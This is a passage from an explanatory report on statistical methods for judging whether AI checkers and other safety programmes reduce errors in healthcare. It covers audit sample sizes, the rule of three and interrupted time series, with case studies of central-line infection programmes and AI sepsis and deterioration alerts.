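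### Error rates and the disputed 1.5 sigma

An audited order either contains an error or doesn't, so there is no spread to compare with a limit. Six Sigma, a quality method that began at Motorola, instead calculates an equivalent Ppk from the error rate. The pharmacy's 2.0% is 20,000 defects per million opportunities. On a bell curve, 2.0% of values are more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so the rate has a z-value of 2.05. Dividing by three gives an equivalent Ppk of 0.68, which is only the 2.0% on a different scale.

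Many users then add 1.5 and report a "sigma level" of 3.55. Westgard and colleagues explain that the conversion tables assume a process may drift by 1.5 standard deviations unnoticed. The observed defects include the effect of that drift, so adding 1.5 is supposed to recover the short-term performance. People therefore associate six sigma with 3.4 defects per million, the share of a bell curve beyond 4.5 standard deviations, even though the share beyond six is about one per billion.

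The figure of 1.5 has a weak basis outside the factories where it originated. GIGAcalculator, a website of statistical tools, traces it to observations of Motorola's own processes and says later justifications relied on samples of four items. A control chart of the average of four items has limits 3σ/√4, or 1.5σ, from the centre, so each sample has only a 50% chance of revealing a 1.5σ shift. With samples of nine, the same argument would give a shift of 1.0σ. Mikel Harry, who helped to develop Six Sigma, defends the adjustment on iSixSigma, but as "a mathematical construct of a theoretical nature" rather than a literal shift in the average.

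It is better to leave the shift out of a baseline. Nobody has measured a drift of 1.5 standard deviations in the pharmacy, and a reader who took 3.55 as an unshifted z-value would expect about eight faulty orders a month instead of 800. The direction of the adjustment also varies. Ortiz-Barrios and Alfaro-Saiz subtracted 1.5 from their unit's z-value to get a "long-term" sigma level, so the pharmacy's 2.0% could appear as 0.55, 2.05 or 3.55, depending on the convention.

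The sigma level also depends on how many opportunities for error are counted in each order. If the pharmacy counted the drug, dose, quantity, patient and instructions as five separate opportunities, its 40 errors in 2,000 orders would become 4,000 errors per million opportunities, and its sigma level would rise from 3.55 to 4.15.

Hospitals use these figures for medication errors. *Effectiveness of Six Sigma in Managing Medical Errors* (Ashgar, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at a military hospital in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where prescribing errors fell from 20,532 to 13,760 per million prescriptions and the sigma level rose from 3.5 to 3.7. These levels match the error rates only if the team added 1.5. A one-third reduction in errors therefore raised the sigma level by 0.2. The larger problem is that the error counts came from incident reports, which capture a small and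 variable share of actual errors. The hospital also planned to start extracting errors automatically from its prescribing system during the follow-up, so the way it counted errors may have changed.

Elhag, Albiladi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical process control within the Six Sigma DMAIC framework*, calculated a sigma level from synthetic data on medication errors in Mecca and Jeddah. They had set the error rate at about 5.8%, which would have given a sigma level of about 3.1, but the software that generated the records produced a rate of 16.05%. They warn that the resulting sigma level of 2.49 doesn't describe any real pharmacy.

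Capability indices work best in health care where staff measure something on a continuous scale against a limit with a medical basis. Clinical laboratories are the clearest case. Westgard and colleagues define a test's sigma as its allowable error minus its bias, divided by its standard deviation. This sigma is three times Cpk. A test with an allowable error of 10%, a bias of 1% and a standard deviation of 2% has a sigma of 4.5. The laboratory measures the bias and standard deviation directly, so it has no reason to assume a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

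For the pharmacy's audits, a plain rate with an interval is better. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Forty errors in 2,000 orders give an error rate of 2.0%, with an interval from about 1.4% to 2.6%. A year of audits at the same rate would narrow the interval to between 1.8% and 2.2%.

### How many orders to audit

The number of orders the pharmacy needs depends on the smallest improvement it wants to detect. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a change when none has happened, called the significance level. They also usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size, called the power. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂. Each period needs

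n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Change in error rate | Audited orders in each period | Months at 2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 1.2 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 5.4 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 37 |

Halving the size of the improvement roughly quadruples the number of orders auditors must read to detect it. In an earlier example, the pharmacy's error rate fell to 1.5% with the AI but would have fallen to 1.7% without it. To detect that gap by comparing the pharmacy with a similar one that had no AI, auditors would have to read about 62,000 orders at each, which would take 31 months.

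With 80% power, an evaluation misses one in five real improvements of the chosen size. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of orders needed to detect a fall to 1.5% from 10,800 to about 14,400, or 7.2 months of orders. The extra time may be worthwhile when deciding whether to keep a system that protects patients.

Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper bounds, because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a vendor says its AI halves errors, and the pharmacy audits only 2,300 orders in each period. If the AI really cuts errors by a quarter, the evaluation has only about a 25% chance of detecting it. The true fall would be 0.5 percentage points, but the measured fall would have to be at least 0.75 points to be statistically significant. A small study can therefore miss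 a useful AI or exaggerate its benefit.

Detecting an improvement is also easier than measuring its size. If the pharmacy audits 10,800 orders in each period and finds a fall of exactly 0.5 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points, or 60 to 340 orders a month. A manager comparing the AI's benefits with its price might need a narrower range. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning a study around the width of the interval when estimating the size of an effect. The pharmacy would need to audit about 12,000 orders, or six months' worth, to know its baseline to within a quarter of a percentage point.

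By the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a pharmacy needs only about 5,700 orders to detect a fall in its error rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. The formula treats the baseline as exactly known, which is wrong if the pharmacy has estimated it from a few months of audits. But a long record brings the requirement close to that figure. With the 25 months and 50,000 audited orders from the control chart, the pharmacy would need about 6,000 orders after the AI starts, or three months.

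All these figures assume that each order is an independent piece of evidence. Errors tend to cluster, because some pharmacists miss more than others and some days are busier. Naqvi and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of orders from each cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters. If auditors read 100 orders from each of 20 pharmacists every month and the ICC is only 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, and the 10,800 orders become about 21,500. The penalty is smaller if the same pharmacists work in both periods. Auditors can also reduce it by reading a few orders from each of many pharmacists and shifts. A trend analysis also needs enough separate months, which the next section discusses.

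### When serious harm is rare

Suppose that four of the pharmacy's 40,000 orders a month cause serious harm, a rate of one in 10,000. By the same formula, detecting a 25% fall, to three a month, takes about 2.2 million orders in each period. That is 55 months of orders before the AI is introduced and 55 months after, even if the pharmacy finds every harmful order. By then staff would have changed, and the vendor would probably have replaced the AI several times.

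Audits can't help, because a sample of 2,000 orders would include a harmful one only about once every five months.

Large effects are easier to detect. If the AI halved serious harm, the pharmacy would need about 12 months in each period. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, suggest pooling data with other centres, or choosing an outcome with more events, when a study can't reach the sample size it needs. Ten similar pharmacies could detect the 25% fall with five and a half months in each period, if they all counted harm in the same way. One pharmacy could do it in the same time by including moderate harm, if that brought the total to 40 cases a month. But a fall in the total could then come entirely from the milder cases.

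### The rule of three

Sometimes the count after an AI arrives is zero, and it is tempting to conclude that the danger has gone. The rule of three shows how much risk could remain. If each order has a probability p of causing an event, the chance of seeing none in n orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the upper 95% limit on the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

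Suppose that errors at the invented pharmacy cause one death every two years. The pharmacy installs an AI and has no deaths in the first year. It has filled 480,000 orders, so the upper limit on the death rate is 3 in 480,000, or three deaths a year. The data are compatible with a death rate six times as high as before. Even if the AI had no effect, about 60% of years would pass without a death.

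The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an incident system captures only one in ten cases of serious harm, a year with no reports is still compatible with up to about 30 cases, because the effective sample is a tenth as large.

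Drug-safety researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients, because seeing no liver problems among them would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems among that many patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. An organisation evaluating an AI would also need a comparison group, because some errors would happen without the AI.

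Some statisticians object that the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overestimate grows when analysts combine several risks. If the pharmacy tracked ten kinds of harm, saw none of them and added up the ten limits, it would get 30/n, although the limit for all ten together is still 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can also overstate how common a side effect is when none was seen in a trial.

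*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine the zero count with what people already know about the risk, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is sensible for a familiar process with years of records, but riskier for a new AI, because the pharmacy's records describe the process without it. An analyst who assumes from the start that the AI is no more dangerous than the old process will probably conclude the same after a year with a zero count, even if the AI is more dangerous. The rule of three makes no such assumption, so it is the safer way to report a zero, as long as readers understand that it gives an upper limit on the risk and not an estimate.

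Harm is too rare for most organisations to measure within a useful time, so they usually measure its precursors, such as errors and near misses. The pharmacy has about 800 missed errors and four cases of serious harm a month, so its audits could detect a 25% fall in errors in 5.4 months, while detecting the same fall in harm would take 55 months. Measuring errors is useful only if fewer errors lead to less harm, which a later section examines.

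## How can an AI's effect be separated from a trend that was already under way?

A second invented pharmacy also audits 2,000 orders a month, but its error rate starts at 2.60% and falls by 0.05 percentage points every month. After twelve months the pharmacy installs an AI checker that does nothing useful, and the rate keeps falling at the same pace. It averages 2.33% over the twelve months before the AI and 1.73% over the twelve months after, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the AI had cut errors by 26%.

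The existing trend accounts for the whole gain. The middle of the second period is twelve months later than the middle of the first, and at 0.05 points a month the trend adds up to 0.60 points. A larger audit wouldn't help, because both averages are already correct. The pharmacy needs to estimate what the rate would have been if the trend had continued.

An interrupted time series can separate an AI's effect from an existing trend. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the AI, projects it forward, and checks whether the level or slope changed after the AI began. Here the projected error rate is 2.00% for the first month with the AI and 1.45% for the twelfth. The audited rates match both projections, so the estimated effect is zero.

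### The equation and its coefficients

Most analysts use segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, compare two ways of writing it. The more convenient one is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃X(T − δ) + ε.

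Y is the error rate in a given month, and T is the number of months since the records began, starting at 0. The AI starts when T equals δ, which is 12 here. X is 0 before that and 1 from then on, and ε is the month's random variation. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical AI that does reduce errors.

| Coefficient | Meaning | AI that does nothing | AI that works |
|---|---|---|---|
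| β₀ | Rate at the start of the records | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| β₁ | Monthly change before the AI | −0.05 points | −0.05 points |
| β₂ | Immediate change when the AI starts, compared with the projection | 0 | −0.30 points |
| β₃ | Change in the monthly slope after that | 0 | −0.02 points |

The AI's effect in any later month is β₂ + β₃(T − δ). The working AI cuts the rate by 0.30 points in its first month and by 0.52 points (0.30 + 11 × 0.02) in its twelfth.

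The other version of the equation multiplies X by T instead of by T − δ. It gives the same two lines, but its β₂ is the gap between them at month 0, before the AI existed, and the immediate effect is β₂ + β₃δ. For the working AI, β₂ is −0.30 + 12 × 0.02, or −0.06 points, so reading it as the immediate effect would understate that effect fivefold.

Wang and colleagues list published papers that make this mistake. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) use the second version in their tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, and call β₂ the level change. This causes no error in their worked example because they leave out the slope term.

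Wang and colleagues re-analysed data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems in Sicily before and after January 2005, when Italy banned smoking in indoor public places. Admissions had been rising by about 0.01 per thousand people a month, and they dropped by 0.25 per thousand when the ban began (p = 0.002). The gap between the trend lines at month 0 was −0.29 (p = 0.18). A reader who mistook that gap for the immediate effect would have concluded that there was no clear evidence the ban had any effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would also have been misleading, because the rising trend would have hidden more than half of the drop and perhaps all of it.

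### Choices to make before seeing the results

The analyst first has to set the start date, which for an AI checker should be the day staff first see its output. Any months in shadow mode belong to the baseline, since the AI could not yet have influenced anyone. If the vendor later replaces the model with a very different one, that counts as a second interruption with its own date.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape of the effect in advance, based on what is known about the intervention. Staff may take weeks to learn which flags to trust, for example, so the pharmacy might leave the first two months out of both trend lines. An analyst who tries several start dates, delays and slopes and keeps the best fit is likely to mistake random scatter for an effect.

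Seasonal changes can look like an effect of the AI. Suppose a pharmacy's error rate is 2.3% from October to March, when the wards are full, and 1.7% from April to September. If it installs an AI in April and compares the next six months with the previous six, it will see the same 26% fall as the second pharmacy, although again the AI had no effect. Analysts can add a term for each calendar month or a smooth yearly wave to the equation, but they need more than one year of baseline to estimate either, because in a single year a busy winter at the start looks just like a falling trend.

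The analyst also has to allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. A pharmacy that is short-staffed in May is probably still short-staffed in June, so the two months are not fully independent evidence. If each month's scatter has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, a long series gives as much information about its average as an independent series two-thirds as long. Ordinary regression ignores this and makes the results look too certain. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say that adjusting for seasons often removes most of the autocorrelation, and they recommend testing for what remains.

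The last addition is a control series, which tracks the same measure over the same months at a place without the AI. If the error rate drops 0.40 points below its projection at the pharmacy with the AI and 0.15 points below at a sister pharmacy without it, the AI's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.25 points. The control also adds random scatter, which increases the uncertainty by about 40% (a factor of √2) if the two pharmacies audit the same number of orders.

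### How many months the analysis needs

Projecting a trend takes much more data than comparing two averages. With twelve months on each side and 2,000 audited orders a month, Wang and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of β₂ gives a 95% interval of about half a point either way. The second pharmacy's regression would give an estimate near zero on average, but a single year of data could easily produce an estimate that its useless AI had cut errors by 0.4 points. The interval for a change in slope is about 0.07 points a month either way, which is wider than the existing trend.

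By the same formula, detecting an immediate fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with 80% power takes about 22 months of data both before and after the AI is introduced, compared with 5.4 months for the simple comparison in the previous section. Even 25 flat months on a control chart can't rule out a fall of 0.017 percentage points a month, or 0.2 points a year, so a flat chart isn't enough reason for a pharmacy to save time by leaving out the trend.

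Published rules of thumb set a minimum of three, six, eight or ten time points both before and after a change. *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series* (Hawley, Ali and colleagues, 2019) showed why no such rule is enough. The study simulated thousands of series in which 3.5% of patients had an event, varying the number of time points and of patients at each. With 14 points on each side, detecting an immediate 34% fall took more than 1,000 patients per point. Nearly all the designs were too weak to detect an immediate 15% fall. Three points on each side were enough only when the effect and the samples were both very large. This fits with *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a simulation study of learning losses in the pandemic, which concludes that many time points are not always necessary.

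Hawley and colleagues also found that lengthening a series by putting fewer patients in each point usually gained very little power. So a pharmacy that audits 500 orders a week instead of 2,000 a month gets four times as many points but hardly any more power to detect an effect. The weekly points still help to show when a change happened and to estimate autocorrelation.

In *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, Linden (2025) ran 10,000 simulations for each of many designs with 10 to 100 time points. Designs with 10 points gave unreliable results throughout. With 20 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the analysis could reliably detect only level changes of at least 30%. That threshold depends on the random monthly scatter, which Linden set at 10% of the starting level. The pharmacy's scatter is about 16% of its error rate, so its equivalent threshold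 would be nearly 50%.

In Linden's worked example, a small medical practice plans to install an AI program that writes up consultations, and expects its weekly billing to grow slowly from 500 units as doctors save time. Linden calculates that the practice needs 34 weeks of data, 17 of them with the AI. His figure assumes a rise of 0.20 units a week, and by the formula for β₃ a rise that small would be detectable in 34 weeks only if billing normally varied by about one unit a week. If it varied by 20 units, which seems more likely for a medical practice, the study would need about 125 weeks of data before the AI is installed and 125 after. Anyone planning such an evaluation should first use a baseline to measure this ordinary variation.

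Studies differ on whether the AI should start in the middle of the series. Zhang, Wagner and Ross-Degnan (2011), in *Simulation-based power calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, found less power when the two periods were unequal. Hawley and colleagues found this only for changes in slope, with little difference for immediate changes, as did Linden. These results favour starting the audits early, since a pharmacy can't lengthen its baseline after the AI is running.

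### What happened when researchers re-analysed published studies

Ramsay, Matowe and colleagues (2003), in *Interrupted Time Series Designs in Health Technology Assessment*, checked 58 studies of media campaigns and clinical guidelines. They judged that 37 had used the wrong analysis, most often a t-test comparing the averages before and after, as in the second pharmacy's 26%. They recovered the data for 33 of these, mostly by scanning the published graphs, and re-analysed them with regression. All 33 had originally reported an effect, but the re-analysis found no significant change in level or slope in 15 of them.

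Some of those 15 interventions may still have worked. The studies typically had about ten data points before the change and six to twelve after, too few to detect most effects. The re-analysis shows that their evidence was weaker than they reported. Only eight of the 33 had a statistically significant trend before the change.

Even among suitable methods, the choice can determine whether a change appears statistically significant. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) applied six methods to 190 published series. Pairs of methods disagreed about significance in 4% to 25% of the series, depending on the pair. When a pair disagreed, the same method usually found the significant change. For immediate changes, the largest gap was between a common correction to ordinary regression and a more cautious method designed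 for small samples. The first found a significant change that the second did not in 20% of series, and the reverse happened in 1%.

Short series are the main difficulty. With fewer than about 12 points, every method that estimated autocorrelation tended to give negative values. These are probably wrong, because two of the methods gave higher estimates for longer series. The pharmacy would do better to choose a cautious method in advance than to test twelve months of data for autocorrelation and conclude that there is none.

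Choosing in advance protects a result only if the analysts keep to their choice. Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, found 44 interrupted time series studies that had published a plan and later results. In 20 of them, the number of time points before or after the change differed from the plan in a way that could have affected the findings, and 14 of those gave no reason. Ten had changed the method of analysis. There can be good reasons for such changes, such as late data, but unless the analysts explain them, a reader can't tell whether they were made to get a better result.

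### Threats that a projection doesn't remove

A projection removes the existing trend only if the trend would have continued, which is doubtful over long periods. If it kept falling by 0.05 points a month, the second pharmacy's error rate would reach zero after 52 months, and no pharmacy achieves that. Analysts can reduce the problem by modelling the rate as falling by a constant percentage each month, but the result still becomes less trustworthy with each further year of projection.

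If something else changes in the same month that the AI is introduced, its effect can look the same as an effect of the AI. Ramsay and colleagues found that 38 of the 58 studies they reviewed had not ruled this out. In one example they give, the Royal College of Radiologists sent British family doctors a booklet in 1990 on the proper use of X-rays. Doctors requested fewer X-rays in the year after the booklet than in the year before it, and the evaluators credited the booklet. But major reforms to the National Health Service had begun at about the same time, and nobody had checked whether requests were already falling. An AI checker is also usually introduced with other changes, often new ordering software, staff training and closer attention from managers.

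A control series can separate the AI's effect from other changes only if the control site goes through those changes too. Where no such site exists, the pharmacy can use a control outcome, a kind of error that the AI doesn't check. If the AI checks doses but not labels, and label errors fall just as much as dose errors, something other than the AI is probably responsible. An organisation can also turn the AI off temporarily and see whether the error rate returns to its projected path, although that would be hard to justify if the AI seemed to be protecting patients.

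The trend line accounts for much of a gradual change in the measuring method, but a sudden change is counted in β₂. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention a possible gradual change in Italy, where hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000 and may have diagnosed more or fewer heart attacks as a result. Ramsay and colleagues thought changes in measurement were a small threat in the studies they reviewed, because the data came from routine records that a media campaign or guideline was unlikely to alter. The threat is larger for an AI checker that logs errors itself, so the audit has to continue unchanged.

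A sudden change in the mix of cases can also distort the estimate of the AI's effect. An ageing population changes the mix slowly, so its effect becomes part of the trend, but a new cancer ward that opens in the month the AI starts sends the pharmacy harder orders all at once. The pharmacy can plot the share of complex orders alongside the error rate, or analyse complex and simple orders separately.

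Linden notes that supporters of the design say it controls for regression to the mean. A long baseline does help, but a short one can make the problem worse. In the earlier example, managers bought an AI after eleven months at 2.0% and one at 2.6%. Comparing averages makes a useless AI appear to cut errors by only 0.05 points. A regression line through the same twelve months slopes upward because the bad month comes last. It projects 2.20% for the first month with the AI and 2.45% for the twelfth, when the useless AI appears to cut errors by 0.45 points. The pharmacy should leave the month that prompted the purchase out of the baseline, or keep auditing for several months between the decision to buy and the AI's start.

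### Starting at different sites at different times

An organisation with several sites can do better by installing the AI in stages. Sites that are still waiting show how the error rate changes without it. Suppose a hospital group divides its pharmacies into four groups and adds one group each quarter. The error rate is falling by 0.15 points a quarter everywhere, and the AI cuts it by a further 0.40 points.

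| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.60% | 2.05% (AI) | 1.90% (AI) | 1.75% (AI) | 1.60% (AI) |
| B | 2.60% | 2.45% | 1.90% (AI) | 1.75% (AI) | 1.60% (AI) |
| C | 2.60% | 2.45% | 2.30% | 1.75% (AI) | 1.60% (AI) |
| D | 2.60% | 2.45% | 2.30% | 2.15% | 1.60% (AI) |

In each quarter from the second to the fourth, the rate is 0.40 points lower in the groups with the AI than in the others, and this comparison doesn't require projecting a trend. A coincidental event is also much less likely to explain the result, because it would have to affect each group in the quarter when that group started using the AI.

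If the AI had no effect, all four rows would read 2.60, 2.45, 2.30, 2.15 and 2.00. The analyst must compare sites within the same quarter, because more sites have the AI in the later quarters, when errors are lower anyway. Even with an ineffective AI, pooling all the quarters would give an average error rate of 2.15% with the AI and 2.45% without it, a false gain of 0.30 points.

When a lottery decides the order in which sites get the AI, the design is a randomised stepped-wedge trial, named after the staircase that the AI cells form in the table. If there is no lottery, the most enthusiastic or best-staffed sites tend to go first, and their staff might have improved faster even without the AI. Few organisations can install a system everywhere on the same day, so drawing lots for the order adds little work.

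In a staged design, staff at waiting sites may hear about the AI and start double-checking the same things, or may try harder to avoid looking worse. Either would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. With only four groups, a lottery can also produce an uneven comparison by chance, and the last group may receive a newer version of the AI than the first.

### Michigan: from 7.7 to 1.4

The Keystone project, which aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines in Michigan intensive care units, shows how much the design of an evaluation can matter. It promoted five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, covering the patient with full-size sterile drapes, inserting the line below the collarbone where possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Units used a checklist of these practices and a trolley that held the right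 equipment, and the project also worked on teamwork and attitudes to safety.

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reported results from 103 units and 375,757 catheter-days, where each day a patient has a line in place counts as one. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days at baseline to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The baseline mean was much higher than the median because some units had very high rates. The estimated reduction was 66% in a regression model that allowed for differences between units, compared with 82% from the raw means.

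The study followed one group of units over time without a control group. It also compared each period with the baseline rather than with a projected trend, so it couldn't show how far infections would have fallen without the project.

### England: from 3.7 to 1.48

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the result with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011. Of the country's 223 intensive care units, 215 sent in at least some data. The units joined in four groups, starting with a pilot in the north-east. Each group attended a training day on collecting data and, some months later, another on preventing infections. The months in between gave each group its own baseline.

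The headline figures resemble Michigan's. The mean rate in adult units fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last, a drop of 60%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first quarter covers the 15 adult units in the pilot and the last covers units across the country. Rates in children's units also fell, from 5.65 to 2.89, but there were too few infections to rule out chance.

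The staged design allowed further checks, and all of them were evidence against the programme being the cause. The analysts fitted a regression much like the one above, with the second training day as the interruption, and found that the decline did not speed up afterwards. Each new group of adult units also joined with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training, as in the table above when the AI has no effect. Hospitals had been improving at the same pace while they waited to join.

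The third check used line infections that patients had caught elsewhere before arriving in intensive care as a control outcome, since the programme did nothing to prevent them. These fell in parallel with infections acquired inside the units, whose share of the total stayed about the same throughout. This evidence is a little weaker than the rest, because nobody had counted how many patients outside intensive care had lines. The number of lines in use inside the units barely changed, so it can't explain the fall there.

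If every English unit had joined on the same day, the evaluation would have shown a 60% reduction and an infection rate that almost matched Michigan's.

### Why the English programme added so little

One explanation is that English hospitals had already made most of the improvement. They had been required to report bloodstream infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA since 2001, and the health department had promoted nearly the same list of line practices since 2007. MRSA bloodstream infections halved between 2008 and 2011. The English units also started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, and in any given month almost two-thirds of them reported no infections.

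Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, looked for reasons inside the hospitals. They used the same visits to 17 participating units that had shown how differently units counted infections. Staff at one unit said the programme had transformed their care. Five units credited it with strengthening work they had already begun, and 11 attributed little or nothing to it. The researchers saw the recommended practices in use in all 17 units, and also in two that had not joined.

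The English programme also differed from the original in Michigan. Units in Michigan met every six months and held regular conference calls, which may have built a shared sense of purpose. English units met only at the training days, and the organisers dropped the calls because few people joined them. Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist while inserting a line. Many staff saw the programme as one more order from the government.

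These accounts rely on what staff believed had influenced them, and people may not notice how a national campaign affects their habits. One of the researchers had also helped to lead the programme, although the findings are hardly favourable to it. Still, the pattern fits the infection figures well. Most units were improving for reasons that predated the programme, as would be expected if a strong trend was already under way.

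It is also possible that the programme worked and the study design hid its effect. The materials were on a public website from the start, so waiting units could adopt them early, and some may have tried harder because their turn was coming. If so, the waiting units don't show what would have happened in England without the programme. Units also reported their own infections while national bodies were watching, so changes in reporting may explain part of the fall. A check of records at 17 units found good agreement between local staff and outside reviewers, but those units were a small, self-selected group. The evaluation therefore can't rule out an effect, but it does show that the 60% fall doesn't measure it.

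An AI checker could easily face the same situation. If pharmacists already have software that warns of dangerous doses and errors are falling, an AI that finds the same errors may add little, however accurate it is. A low and falling baseline is a reason to expect a small gain and plan a larger evaluation.

### Controlled tests of the Michigan programme

Given the English result, Michigan's fall might also have been part of a wider trend. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe two later studies with control groups. One compared 95 hospitals in the Keystone project with 364 others in the surrounding region and found that deaths in hospital had fallen more in the Keystone group. Deaths within 30 days, which also cover patients who die after going home, did not differ significantly. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so those in Michigan may have differed in other ways.

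The other study was stronger because it randomly assigned hospitals outside Michigan to the programme or to a comparison group. Infections were already declining, but they declined faster in the hospitals that used the programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that the effects in Michigan were probably real, though neither study shows how much of the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 the project caused.

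The Safer Patients Initiative, which ran in British hospitals from 2004 to 2008, failed this kind of test because the control hospitals improved just as much on the measures described earlier.

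## What have hospital alert and monitoring systems shown against their earlier record?

Hospitals have evaluated alert and monitoring systems against baselines of three months to eight years, and only some of the evaluations had a control group. Some of the systems are AI alerts, which use a model trained on past patients' records to predict who will deteriorate. Others are rule-based alerts, which go off when measurements such as temperature or blood pressure cross limits that people have set, or display software, which gathers information from the hospital's records onto screens. Measuring a gain poses the same problem for all three, but only evaluations of AI alerts are evidence about AI.

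### COMPOSER: a fall measured against a predicted rise

COMPOSER is an AI sepsis alert that uses a neural network to predict, from vital signs and blood tests, whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. A nurse who opens the chart of a high-risk patient sees a warning and can message the doctor. The University of California San Diego switched it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

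In-hospital deaths among these patients fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. This drop of 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths, could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a larger gain of 1.9 points, or 22 lives, because its statistical model predicted that deaths would have risen to 11.4% without the AI. More than half of the reported gain comes from this predicted rise, which nobody observed. In the notation of the first section, B is 10.3%, A is 9.5% and C is 11.4%.

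There was reason to predict a rise, because the period with the AI ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The model used for the prediction adjusted for season, age, severity and Covid infection, among other things. But the baseline covered less than two full winters, both with large Covid waves, so it gave little information about an ordinary winter. The prediction's 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the actual rate was only just below it.

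The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, so the alert may also have brought milder cases into the group, as earlier recognition of sepsis tends to do. Sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. However, winter infections could explain the extra patients, and the typical severity score was the same in both periods, so this concern casts doubt on the result but does not disprove it.

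The evidence that care improved is stronger. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The model predicted 48.4% without the AI, so this gain hardly depends on the projection. Incomplete treatment fell from 51.7% to 46.6%, the closest the study comes to showing a fall in an error rate.

Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both departments started using the AI at the same time, so there was no control group. Boussina and colleagues report that no other improvement project was running, which removes one other possible explanation, but nurses received training and frequent feedback along with the software.

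### A three-month baseline and an eight-year one

VitalCare, an AI alert from the Korean company AITRICS, predicts death, resuscitation or an unplanned move to intensive care. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for AITRICS, evaluated it at a hospital in Jeonju in *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared a baseline of the three winter months before staff began using the alert with the same months a year later. This accounts for seasonal differences but leaves no way to estimate a trend, and there was no control group.

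Unplanned moves to intensive care fell from 69.4 to 60.7 per 1,000 admissions, and deaths fell from 19.7 to 16.8 per 1,000 (about 106 deaths in the first winter and 97 in the second). The paper's p-values, 0.03 and 0.12, come from one-tailed tests, which can detect only improvement. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06 and 0.25, so chance could explain both results, although the study was too small to rule out a real benefit.

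The hospital had a longer record of emergency resuscitation calls. The rate was 11.69 per 1,000 patients in 2019, 10.34 in 2020, 9.32 in 2021 and 10.19 in 2022, then dropped to 7.93 in 2023, when the hospital introduced VitalCare. The paper compares 2023 with the average of the four earlier years and reports a 25% reduction. A straight line through those four years would predict about 9.0 for 2023, which cuts the reduction to about 12%. Four points are too few to trust the line, but the estimated reduction clearly depends on whether the analysis includes a trend.

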